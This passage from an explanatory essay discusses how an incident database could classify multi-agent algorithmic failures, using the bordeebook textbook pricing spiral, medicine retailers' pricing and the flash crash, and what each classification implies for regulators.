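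The two parts also need different evidence. Anyone with the textbook's price history can work out the mechanism, but the sellers' relationship depends partly on whether bordeebook had a copy, and Eisen could only guess at that. An incident database should therefore allow "unknown" for the goals and still record the mechanism. It would also need to include outsiders among the parties, or the label for the medicine retailers would leave out the customers who paid more.

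The flash crash is the hardest case to classify. The label "partly opposed goals, feedback loop" is accurate for the E-mini but leaves out the share dealers, who also had partly opposed goals but withdrew for a different reason. The crash therefore needs at least two entries. The first would record a feedback loop between selling and trading volume, driven by fixed rules that already contained the owners' goals. The second would record dealers who were still making decisions based on their goals, and who withdrew because each feared being the only one still bidding.

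That detail makes the label longer but changes what a regulator would do next. For the E-mini, the regulator would look at selling programs that follow volume and at when to pause trading. For the shares, it would also have to ask what would make a dealer willing to keep bidding.
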